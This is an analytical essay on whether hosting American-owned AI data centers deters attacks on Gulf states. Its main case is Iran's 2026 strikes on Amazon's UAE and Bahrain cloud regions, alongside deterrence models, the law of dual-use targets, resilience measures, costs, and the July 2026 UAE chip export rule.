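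How much a rival would gain from an attack also depends on what the patron keeps abroad. If the model of compute denial is right, destroying one foreign campus would barely slow the AI program of a country that had dozens of others. But if the campus in Abu Dhabi became the world's most powerful training site, as the American official suggested, a single strike could interrupt a decisive project.

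Even a strike that did little physical damage could serve as a warning. According to the compute-denial model, governments are more likely to attempt a small strike that they can present as limited and pair with an offer to negotiate. A hosted site suits that purpose better than any target on the patron's own soil, and striking one would add a step to Delaney's ladder between covert sabotage and missiles aimed at the American mainland. Supporters of MAIM could welcome this step because it would let China show it was serious before the stakes became nuclear. But it would also make missile strikes easier to begin, and the host would be under fire while the two larger powers worked out what the strike meant.

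## Iran's strikes on American-owned data centers in the Gulf, 2026

Hosted compute first came under fire in the war of 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, and by the next day it was also hitting Amazon data centers.

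### What happened to Amazon's sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents out computing power and storage from groups of data centers called regions. It opened one region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the UAE in 2022. Each region has several *availability zones* with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or power cut in one zone does not stop the others.

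On 1 March AWS reported that "objects" had struck a data center in one of its three UAE zones and started a fire, according to 404 Media. Firefighters shut off the building's power. A second UAE zone also failed, and on Monday a zone in Bahrain went offline. According to The Stack, AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported the problem. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) quotes AWS's later statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another had hit close to the site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

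Accounts differ on the time of day of the strikes. AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is late afternoon in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, places the strikes before sunrise. The AWS time is better evidence because it comes from Amazon's own record of when its building caught fire.

Companies usually protect themselves by spreading their systems across several zones in one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this failed when two of the three UAE zones went down together. Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region stopped working or slowed down. Apps such as the ride-hailing service Careem and the food-delivery service Talabat soon recovered. The business news service EnterpriseAM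 restored its website by moving it to another Amazon region and recovering the missing data from its local systems.

AWS warned almost immediately that repairs would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April it said the UAE region would take several more months to recover. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported 37 services still disrupted there, and AWS had stopped billing customers in the region.

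Service in Bahrain deteriorated in the meantime. Kong, a software company that ran its Middle East service from there, logged rising errors on 23 March and by 2 April had no timeline for restoring service (Kong status page, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). The database company MongoDB was telling customers in both regions to move immediately rather than wait for repairs (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

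Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported the outcome six months after the first strikes.

| AWS region | Lost in early March | Lost later | What AWS announced on 15 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Two of three zones | | It cannot recover data stored only in one zone, and is still working on the other two |
| Bahrain | One zone | A second zone in the spring, which took the whole region offline | It cannot recover any data stored only in the region, and will give its next update in early 2027 |

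Most customers had moved before then, using backups or copying whatever they could still reach. By comparison, Saudi Arabia took weeks to restore the oil output it lost at Abqaiq.

Only a small part of Iran's firepower did this damage. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through, according to Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute. The defenders stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. Soliman concludes that defending data centers is feasible, but a 95% success rate is not very reassuring for a fixed building. If every drone has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker that sends 14 at one site has about a 50% chance of hitting it at least once. The Gulf's air defenses were designed to protect bases and cities, not data centers, and these rates include attacks on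 all of them.

### Target lists, a ceasefire and a disputed strike

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the part of Iran's armed forces that runs most of its missile and drone attacks, claimed responsibility for the March strikes. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Tasnim, a news agency linked to the IRGC, then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

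Around the beginning of April the IRGC widened its threat to include companies such as Apple, Intel and Meta, and told their employees to leave their workplaces. In a video a few days later, General Zolfaghari threatened the Stargate UAE site if Trump bombed Iran's power plants and desalination facilities.

A ceasefire was in force by late April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The United States struck the Iranian coast in late June after an attack on a commercial ship, and the two sides then made another agreement to stop (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*). By 8 July the truce was failing again (Turse 2026, *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*). Trump soon declared it "over", and the United States began bombing Iran every night.

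On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, according to CNBC's *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* dates the claim to 20 July. Iran said it was retaliating for an American attack on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which is still under construction. Bahrain said only that it had intercepted Iranian attacks and did not name the targets. Amazon did not comment.

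It is still unclear whether the July strike happened. Just Security reported it as fact, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence and noted that the region had already been offline for months. AWS's September announcement doesn't settle the matter, because it attributed the loss in Bahrain to damage across several zones, which the spring attacks had already caused. Iran either fired cruise missiles at a region that no longer worked or chose a claim that outsiders would find hard to disprove.

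Iranian state television still treated Amazon's losses as an achievement. PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026) reported the losses the day after AWS announced them.

By early December, talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). No further attack on a data center has been publicly reported since the July claim.

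### Stargate UAE and the campus around it

The site that Iran threatened in April differs from Amazon's in ownership, size and purpose. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a 5-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to be the largest project of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under the original plan, it would cover about 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

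The campus was designed for American chips and customers, but G42 leads it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners in Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

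Iran's video included a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus is near Al Dhafra, an air base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war. The base might help protect the campus, because air defenses around Al Dhafra may cover both and a missile that missed the servers could kill American soldiers. But Iran was already firing at the area because of the base.

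There is no public report that Iran hit Stargate UAE. In September, Reuters described it only as a threatened target, and its sources expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection while later phases moved to other sites. According to Just Security, satellite images showed construction continuing in July. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that the builders had taken steps to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building.

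The American partners in Stargate UAE may explain why the campus survived, but several other explanations fit equally well. Iran's threat was conditional on American attacks on its power plants, and as of late May the United States had not bombed them. Iran says the United States did bomb an unfinished nuclear plant in July, and it responded with the claimed strike on Amazon but left Stargate UAE alone. Iran may have thought that a half-built site with few chips wasn't worth the missiles, or that air defenses would stop them. It may also have preferred to keep the campus intact as a hostage, since it could no longer use the campus to restrain the United States after destroying it.

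### Why Iran attacked a commercial cloud

RUSI analysts Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iran's weapons had been fairly accurate elsewhere in the Gulf, and its drones could easily hit something as large as a data center. They are less definite about whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site, where they say debris from a nearby strike caused the damage. Yet Fars, another news agency linked to the IRGC, said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site. Iran may have aimed at it and missed, or Fars may have presented an accident as a success.

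Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest three motives, which could all have applied at once. Iran may have wanted to do economic harm. The Gulf states had spent years attracting technology companies with cheap land and energy and a reputation for safety, and drones over Dubai damaged that reputation. Chinese companies such as Alibaba also operate in the Gulf, but on this account American ownership made the data centers more attractive targets, because technology companies drive much of the growth in the US stock market and Trump's economic agenda depends on it.

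Iran may also have wanted to damage military systems, or find out where they ran. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the American military, runs on AWS. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which also runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. Fars described the Bahrain attack as an attempt "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. But RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular buildings did any military work. It is also not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

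The remaining motive is disruption. People who could not pay a bill or order a taxi experienced the war directly, even if nothing exploded near them.

The wish to impose costs best fits Iran's other targets, which included energy plants and a luxury resort in Dubai. Iran publicly gave the military explanation, but it had reason to do so whatever its real motive, because only that explanation of the three could make the attacks lawful.

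Whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander chose the targets matters a good deal for deterrence, because a local commander choosing targets in the days after Iran's leader died would have had little reason to consider how Washington might react to an attack on Amazon. Jarnecki and Sylvia, however, consider it largely irrelevant who chose them.

### The dual-use claim

Responsible Statecraft is a magazine that favors a smaller American military role abroad. Its article *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making Gulf data centers dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes, after treating investment in them as a test of loyalty.

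Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as binding custom. A data center that normally serves banks can therefore lose its protection if an army uses it.

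An attacker can rarely tell whether a data center is doing military work. RUSI's analysts point out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work runs. Customers can also move their work between regions, so destroying a building may not stop the military work. This weakens the claim that a strike offers a definite military advantage, even where the military use is real.

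Iran's own explanation weakens its legal case, because the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before striking it. If Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out what role it played, it did not know when it fired that the site had a military role. The IRGC's complaint that Amazon supports the American military does not justify the strike either, because a company's military contracts do not make every building it owns a military target.

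Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the attacker should expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. Bank outages and lost records might count against Iran, but lawyers disagree about whether deleted data legally counts as damage. The test also depends on what Iran could have expected in March, not on what Amazon had discovered by September. RUSI's analysts conclude that the strikes would not necessarily have been justified even if the sites had been running American or Israeli military work. Without excusing Iran, they also note that American and Israeli attacks had hit civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital systems.

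The legal question also affects deterrence. A patron that runs military software in commercial data centers gives rivals a reason to attack them and a legal argument for doing so. The patron then has more trouble persuading its own public that the attack was an outrage against civilians.

### Whether Washington responded

The United States does not appear to have retaliated specifically for the attacks on Amazon. It was already bombing Iran when the drones hit, and there is no public record of officials describing any American strike as a response to the damage. After the claimed strike in July, American officials said nothing about the data center.

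Washington responded much more explicitly to attacks on shipping. The American strikes in late June were a response to the attack on one commercial vessel, and US Central Command said that the nightly bombing in July was meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack ships. Trump had also tied the threat against South Pars to Qatar's gas plants. The ships and gas plants were commercial targets, so the United States was not simply ignoring attacks on business. It had a larger economic interest in oil and gas, and bombing launch sites on the coast could help reopen a shipping lane but could not recover Amazon's data.

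Amazon did not press for retaliation either. For the first day it called the drones "objects", and it declined to comment on Iran's claim that the Bahrain site had a military role. A company that sells cloud services worldwide has good reason to avoid becoming a party to a war. Saudi Arabia was similarly restrained after the Abqaiq attack, and in both cases the owner's caution made it easier for Washington not to respond specifically to the attack.

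The public argument in the United States has been about soldiers. An Iranian drone killed six in Kuwait, the deadliest strike on American troops of the war. In December military investigators were still defending the precautions taken before the attack against criticism from families and survivors, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. This focus on soldiers fits the survey evidence that deaths affect public opinion more than damage does, although the deaths in Kuwait did not obviously change how the United States fought.

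The July rule on chip exports to the UAE came closest to a policy response on compute, but it was not directed at Iran.

### What the case tests

Iran was already at war with the United States on 1 March, so its attack on Amazon's data centers could not trigger an American intervention. The case therefore tests only whether American ownership deters a rival from attacking a building once fighting has begun.

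American ownership did not deter Iran from striking Amazon's data centers, and the earlier model suggests why. Suppose destroying a commercial cloud site is worth 5 to Iran, and the United States could add punishment that would cost Iran 30 beyond the bombing it is already suffering. Iran would spare the site only if it thought the chance of that extra punishment was above one in six. Trump's remarks about power plants and South Pars show that the United States did have more to threaten, but it had not tied any such threat to Amazon's servers.

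The record before the war offers little evidence of whether the data centers deterred Iran. Iran did not attack Amazon's Bahrain region from 2019 until 2026, despite several clashes with the United States, but as with West Berlin, there is no sign that it wanted to in those years. The reported strikes stopped during the spring ceasefire and, if the July claim is true, resumed when the bombing did. Iran seems to have attacked the data centers as part of its war with the United States, not for their own sake.

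Iran attacked Bahrain and the UAE largely because they host American forces, and it would almost certainly have done so if Amazon had never built anything there. The case therefore can't show that hosting compute made either country less safe overall. It does show that compute can attract some of the strikes on a country already under attack, even with thousands of American soldiers nearby.

The sites were also unlike the ones that the Gulf states hope will bind Washington to them. Amazon built both regions before the AI deals of 2025, to serve banks, airlines and government offices rather than to train the most advanced AI models. They mattered little to the company's business. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 with much of its Gulf capacity offline, and Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending this year. The war therefore did not show what would happen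 if a rival hit a campus with a large share of America's AI chips.

### A failure to protect, or a failure to intimidate

On the most direct reading, hosting American companies failed to protect the Gulf states. Iran hit the data centers, the United States did not respond separately to these strikes, and some customers permanently lost their data. The hosts wanted protection against an unprovoked attack, but a data center in Abu Dhabi is just as exposed to a war that the United States starts as to one that Iran starts.

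Soliman considers the strikes a failure for Iran because the Gulf still has state investors with long horizons, cheap energy and a useful location. Data takes roughly 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast, which matters for AI services that must respond quickly. Soliman also argues that threatened industries often grow, citing Taiwan's chipmakers, Ukraine's arms makers and South Korea's heavy industry in the 1970s. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

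These comparisons are weaker than they look. China has threatened Taiwan's chip factories but never bombed them. Ukraine and South Korea were building up industries for their own defense and could not move them elsewhere, whereas an American cloud company can build its next site in another country. A data center in India would also serve Indian users faster than one in Abu Dhabi. Soliman accepts that American companies tolerate less risk than Gulf governments do, and reports that some companies were waiting to see how the war ended.

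Events since May partly support both sides. G42 says its campus is progressing as planned. In September, Saudi Arabia's Humain was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers and still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon says it remains committed to its customers in both countries. But the ceasefire in place when Soliman was writing collapsed, AWS gave up on much of the data, and the UAE began to redesign its largest project. OpenAI, which had planned to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, had still not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). A lease can stall for many reasons, including price, but Iran would have wanted this kind of hesitation.

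Both readings can be correct, because one concerns whether hosting American-owned data centers deterred Iran and the other whether Iran's strikes stopped the Gulf states from building more. Soliman's case for continuing to build rests on money, energy and location, so it would hold even if American companies offered no protection. Soliman also recommends new defense arrangements, possibly with the United States, that would give data centers the same priority as energy plants. The Gulf states would not need these arrangements if the presence of American companies were enough to deter Iran.

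## How ownership, staffing, dispersal and air defense change the effect

Iran's strikes hit commercial buildings with few people inside, and the United States did not respond to them separately. Governments and companies could run hosted sites in ways that would make a strike harder to ignore. In the earlier model, a choice about how to run a site helps deter a strike if it adds to *S*, the harm the patron suffers if it ignores its losses, or to *V*, the patron's stake in the host. The choice weakens deterrence if it adds too much to *g*, the rival's gain from destroying the site.

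| Choice | Effect on the patron's reasons to respond | Effect on the rival's gain |
|---|---|---|
| American instead of local ownership | Some increase | Larger, if the rival wants leverage over Washington |
| American employees on site | An increase while they stay | Almost none |
| American troops on site | The largest increase | Small, though it gives the rival a legal argument |
| Running American military systems | An increase among officials, less among voters | Large |
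| A defense treaty with the host | An increase | None |
| A location beside an American base | An increase only if a miss could hit the base | None |

### Ownership

G42, the state-backed company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, may soon be nominally American. Just Security reports that Emirati officials promised to make it mostly American-owned. Under the export rule of July 2026, G42 has to reapply for its privileged access to chips if it has not become a US company by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means.

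This resembles the re-registration of Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag in 1987. That flag committed Washington largely because American warships escorted the tankers, and nobody has offered G42 an equivalent. Iran's published target lists also named American companies, so the change could put the campus among the targets Iran wants to hit. If a rival wants leverage over Washington, American ownership might raise *g* more than *S*.

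### Staff and soldiers

Deaths move public opinion more than damage does, so American employees should add to *S* while leaving *g* almost unchanged. But companies send their people home when a war starts. Amazon put the safety of its staff first throughout its recovery work in Bahrain, and some data center developers in the region relaxed their rules about working on site. The IRGC made it easier to withdraw staff by telling employees of the companies it threatened to leave their workplaces. Schelling's garrison worked because it could not gracefully leave Berlin, whereas civilian employees such as cooling technicians can leave, and should, because they never agreed to the risks a soldier accepts.

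American soldiers running an air defense battery beside the campus would more closely resemble the Berlin garrison. RAND's statistical study found that air defense units had a consistent deterrent effect, and a battery would also stop some of the missiles. However, the patron would face a greater risk of entrapment, since its troops would die protecting a company's building.

### Military work

After the strike that Iran claimed in July, an IRGC spokesperson described Amazon's Bahrain sites as "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images from that month showed damage to two of the sites. The damage supports Iran's claim, although some of it could date from the spring.

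If a site does run military systems, American officials have a stronger reason to protect it, but they also have a reason to hide what it does. A secret tripwire doesn't deter, as the deaths of two American officers on Quemoy in 1954 showed. The rival also has more to gain from an attack, because destroying the site might weaken the patron's forces. The host bears much of this risk without having chosen it. Responsible Statecraft complains that the cloud serving Gulf banks also processed targeting data for a war that Gulf governments had not openly endorsed, though no public evidence shows that the buildings Iran hit did this work.

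### Treaties and bases

A defense treaty makes an attack harder to ignore without giving an attacker more reason to destroy the building. In Musgrave and Ward's experiment, a treaty raised support for intervention slightly more than American troops did. Article 5 covers Norway, where Google is building a large campus. The UAE has no comparable guarantee. In September 2024 the United States named it a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shared at the time. The designation supports joint training, exercises and military cooperation. Morgan Lewis stresses that it differs from being a Major Non-NATO Ally, and neither status commits the United States to fight. The 2025 executive order covers Qatar and mentions infrastructure.

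Israel's strike on Doha showed that a nearby base gives less protection than it might seem to. A base protects a data center only if the two are so close that a missile aimed at the data center could miss and kill soldiers. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus may be that close.

### Why backups weaken the tripwire

Anything that makes a strike less damaging gives the rival less reason to attack, but also gives the patron less reason to respond. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* reports that on 3 March, two days after the first strikes, Amazon urged customers with work in the Middle East to move it to other regions immediately and carry out their disaster recovery plans. Amazon later reported that many customers were running successfully from other parts of the world. Moving the work kept businesses open, but it also reduced the damage Iran had done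 and left Washington with fewer angry companies to answer to.

The earlier example of a strike on the site alone shows how the two effects compare. In that example, *V* is 20, and the rival would lose 30 from retaliation.

| Site | *S* | *g* | *p* | Rival's expected payoff from striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus without backups | 15 | 25 | 0.35 | +5.75 |
| Backups halve both the gain and the price of ignoring it | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.275 | +0.8 |
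| Backups halve the gain, and the patron can ignore the loss | 0 | 12.5 | 0.20 | +4 |
| Backups cut the gain by 80%, and the patron can ignore the loss | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | −2 |

Backups reduce the rival's payoff in every row, so they are worth having. But they have to reduce *g* by much more if they also remove the patron's reason to respond. Cutting *g* by about a third is enough to deter the strike if *S* stays at 15, but *g* has to fall by 70% if *S* falls to zero. Even that relies on the patron's general stake in the host, and a damaged building may not be enough to make the patron act on it. If it isn't, *p* is zero in the last two rows, and the rival will strike whenever its drones cost less than the damage they do.

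Insurance has a similar effect. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding proposed that the US government consider acting as a backup insurer where private policies exclude acts of war. The Treasury would then lose money in an attack, which would give Washington a reason to help defend sites beforehand. But after an attack, a compensated company would have less reason to demand retaliation, and the Treasury would have to pay whether or not the United States retaliated.

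Snyder had a similar worry about building up NATO's conventional forces too far. The Gulf version differs because a cloud company wants its service to survive and does not much mind where it runs, while the host wants the work to stay because it ties the patron to the host.

Atalan reports in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks, and that Amazon and Microsoft were exploring ways to move work from the Gulf to India and Singapore. Atalan recommends that Gulf states back one another up, so that Saudi Arabia or Qatar could take over if the UAE's sites failed. But Iran fired at several Gulf states in the same days of March, so regional backups could fail just as Amazon's backup zones did. That may be why Atalan also wants spare capacity in the United States, India, Singapore,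 Turkey and Europe.

### The UAE's new plan

The UAE has begun to choose resilience for its planned 5-gigawatt campus. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site, according to The Straits Times. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the country is flat desert, but the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountain ranges. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling.

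Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final or how it would affect costs and schedules. The first phase is staying where it is, and its developer, Khazna, expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. According to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), Dubai's planned new airport may also put some facilities below ground.

Moving military data into mountains looks like the soundest part of the plan because it separates the work a rival most wants to destroy from the commercial data halls. A rival might doubt that the separation is complete, but it would have a weaker legal case for attacking the commercial halls.

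Dispersal has a less certain effect. Suppose the UAE divides the campus in the table into five equal sites, each with *g* = 5 and *S* = 3, and the rival would still lose 30 if the patron retaliated. If the patron's stake in the host counts, *p* is 0.23 and the rival expects to lose about 3 by striking any one site. If only *S* counts, *p* is 0.03 and the rival expects to gain nearly 4. Its expected gain from five separate strikes would then be about 20, compared with 16.75 from one strike on the undivided campus. Dispersal can therefore encourage salami tactics, unless the patron adds the strikes together when it decides whether to respond.

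The effect of air defense also depends on how the patron treats small losses. Suppose interceptors stop half of all strikes on the original campus. If the patron is as likely to retaliate for a failed attack as for a successful one, the rival's payoff falls from +5.75 to about −2.4, and it holds back. If the patron does not retaliate for failed attacks, the payoff falls only to +2.9. The United States did not retaliate for Iran's mostly failed attack on Al Udeid in June 2025.

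Better interception makes attacks more expensive. If Gulf defenders stopped 99% of drones rather than 95%, an attacker would need to launch 69 drones instead of 14 for an even chance of at least one hit. Those 69 drones might cost two or three million dollars, still far less than a $30 billion first phase.

### What protection costs

Just Security's wartime estimate for the UAE comes from a model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) that compares ten countries. The model adds up construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue for a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years. Before the war, the UAE ranked first because a project there took about 22 months to start running, compared with 24 in the United States.

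| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Delay matters most in this model. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of capital spending, so a 10% rise in all other capital costs adds only 2% to the total. Building in tunnels and mountain halls may therefore cost the UAE more through delay than through added construction expense. With an 18-month delay, the UAE would fall behind the United States, Finland and Canada, all covered by the North Atlantic Treaty.

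Phillips-Robins and colleagues may assume too low a price for insurance. They cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, which is ten times the rate in their short-war case. An operator that paid this rate every year on a whole site would spend 60% of the site's construction cost on premiums over twelve years. Companies would more likely insure only part of the site or wait for prices to fall.

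Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that perimeter walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center. If that applies to the full price of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, the added cost would be $1.5–2.1 billion, not counting interceptors or tunnels. The government, rather than the investors, may pay for those.

These figures are imprecise, and the modelers call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. The short-war gap is also small. In their American example, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so roughly 1% more revenue would close the gap. But GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that total costs in the two countries were similar, so the UAE has little cost advantage to pay for protection.

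Companies have responded cautiously. Fattah and colleagues report that Amazon agreed to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and that Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026. They also cite an adviser to data center operators who said that local investors were undeterred but that some international investors preferred to wait.

### The July 2026 export rule

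Washington's main decision about Gulf compute during the war was a rule on chips, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July. The rule is narrower than the UAE's new place alongside NATO allies suggests, because only listed organizations can import advanced AI chips without a license. They are Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

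*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), an announcement from the department's export control bureau (BIS), linked the change to the UAE's support in the war against Iran and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. Just Security saw no new Emirati security commitments in return and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The rule also contains no American promise to defend the UAE.

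This combination is awkward for deterrence because the rule lets the prize grow, as more chips can arrive, without any matching commitment that would raise *p*. The added American property raises *S* somewhat. But with the figures used above for a strike on the site alone, a prize of 25 requires an *S* of about 25.5, and there is no evidence in the record of 2026 that Washington values a data center that highly.

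The rule also lets the patron change its mind. G42's approval expires in April, and a later administration could reverse the rest. That gives Washington influence over the UAE, but a commitment does not bind a patron that can easily withdraw it.

### Who depends on whom

Americans' opposition to data centers could make the US government more dependent on foreign hosts. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area, and another survey in which opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. If companies cannot build at home, they will look abroad, and the Gulf is offering land and power.

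This gives the host leverage. It can tax the site, inspect it, require a local partner or, in a serious dispute, cut off the power. Brookings warns that such leverage would be hard to undo because moving a data center is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could give a country or bloc something like OPEC's influence over oil, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, describes Saudi interest in a compute exchange that would shape long-term prices much as OPEC does for crude.

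This power has limits. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Operators also replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a host that seized a site would soon need replacements from the country whose site it had taken.

Bargaining power may still be the most realistic protection a host can gain from compute. Qatar got its security order after its American base had failed to prevent an attack, and when Washington needed its help as a mediator. A Gulf state that hosted much of America's AI capacity could bargain for a defense commitment in peacetime, instead of hoping that a strike would anger American voters. In July 2026, however, the UAE obtained better access to chips but no such commitment.

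If a host did win a firm promise, the patron would risk entrapment, as France did in Chad, where the host's own offensive nearly widened the war. The July rule also ended limits on American support for the UAE's drone programs, so the UAE may become better armed as well as better connected. There is no public evidence that compute has made the UAE bolder toward Iran. So far, the patron has endangered the host by starting a war in which missiles struck the host's territory.

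### Deciding by workload and by host

Brookings argues that the United States should ask which kinds of AI data center work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than whether advanced AI data centers belong abroad at all. The answer would depend on who operates the site, what runs there, what local law allows and how closely the host's aims match Washington's. The August 2026 paper mainly sets out this question, and Brookings plans to develop a framework over the following nine months. Google's philanthropic arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers abroad.

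The case for building data centers abroad is strongest for answering users' requests, because a site near its users responds faster. Much of that work can also move to other sites if one is bombed, so a rival would gain little from an attack. Training the most advanced models benefits much less from being near users, and a destroyed training cluster would be slow and expensive to replace. On Brookings' reasoning, training should stay in the United States or go to the safest allies, such as Canada. American opposition to new data centers makes this harder, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an attack on a site in Abu Dhabi.

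The Gulf governments want the opposite. Hosting a few data halls that answer chatbot questions would give Washington little reason to defend them, but hosting the world's most powerful AI training site might. The work most likely to bring the United States to their defense is therefore the work it has the best reasons to keep out of a rival's range.
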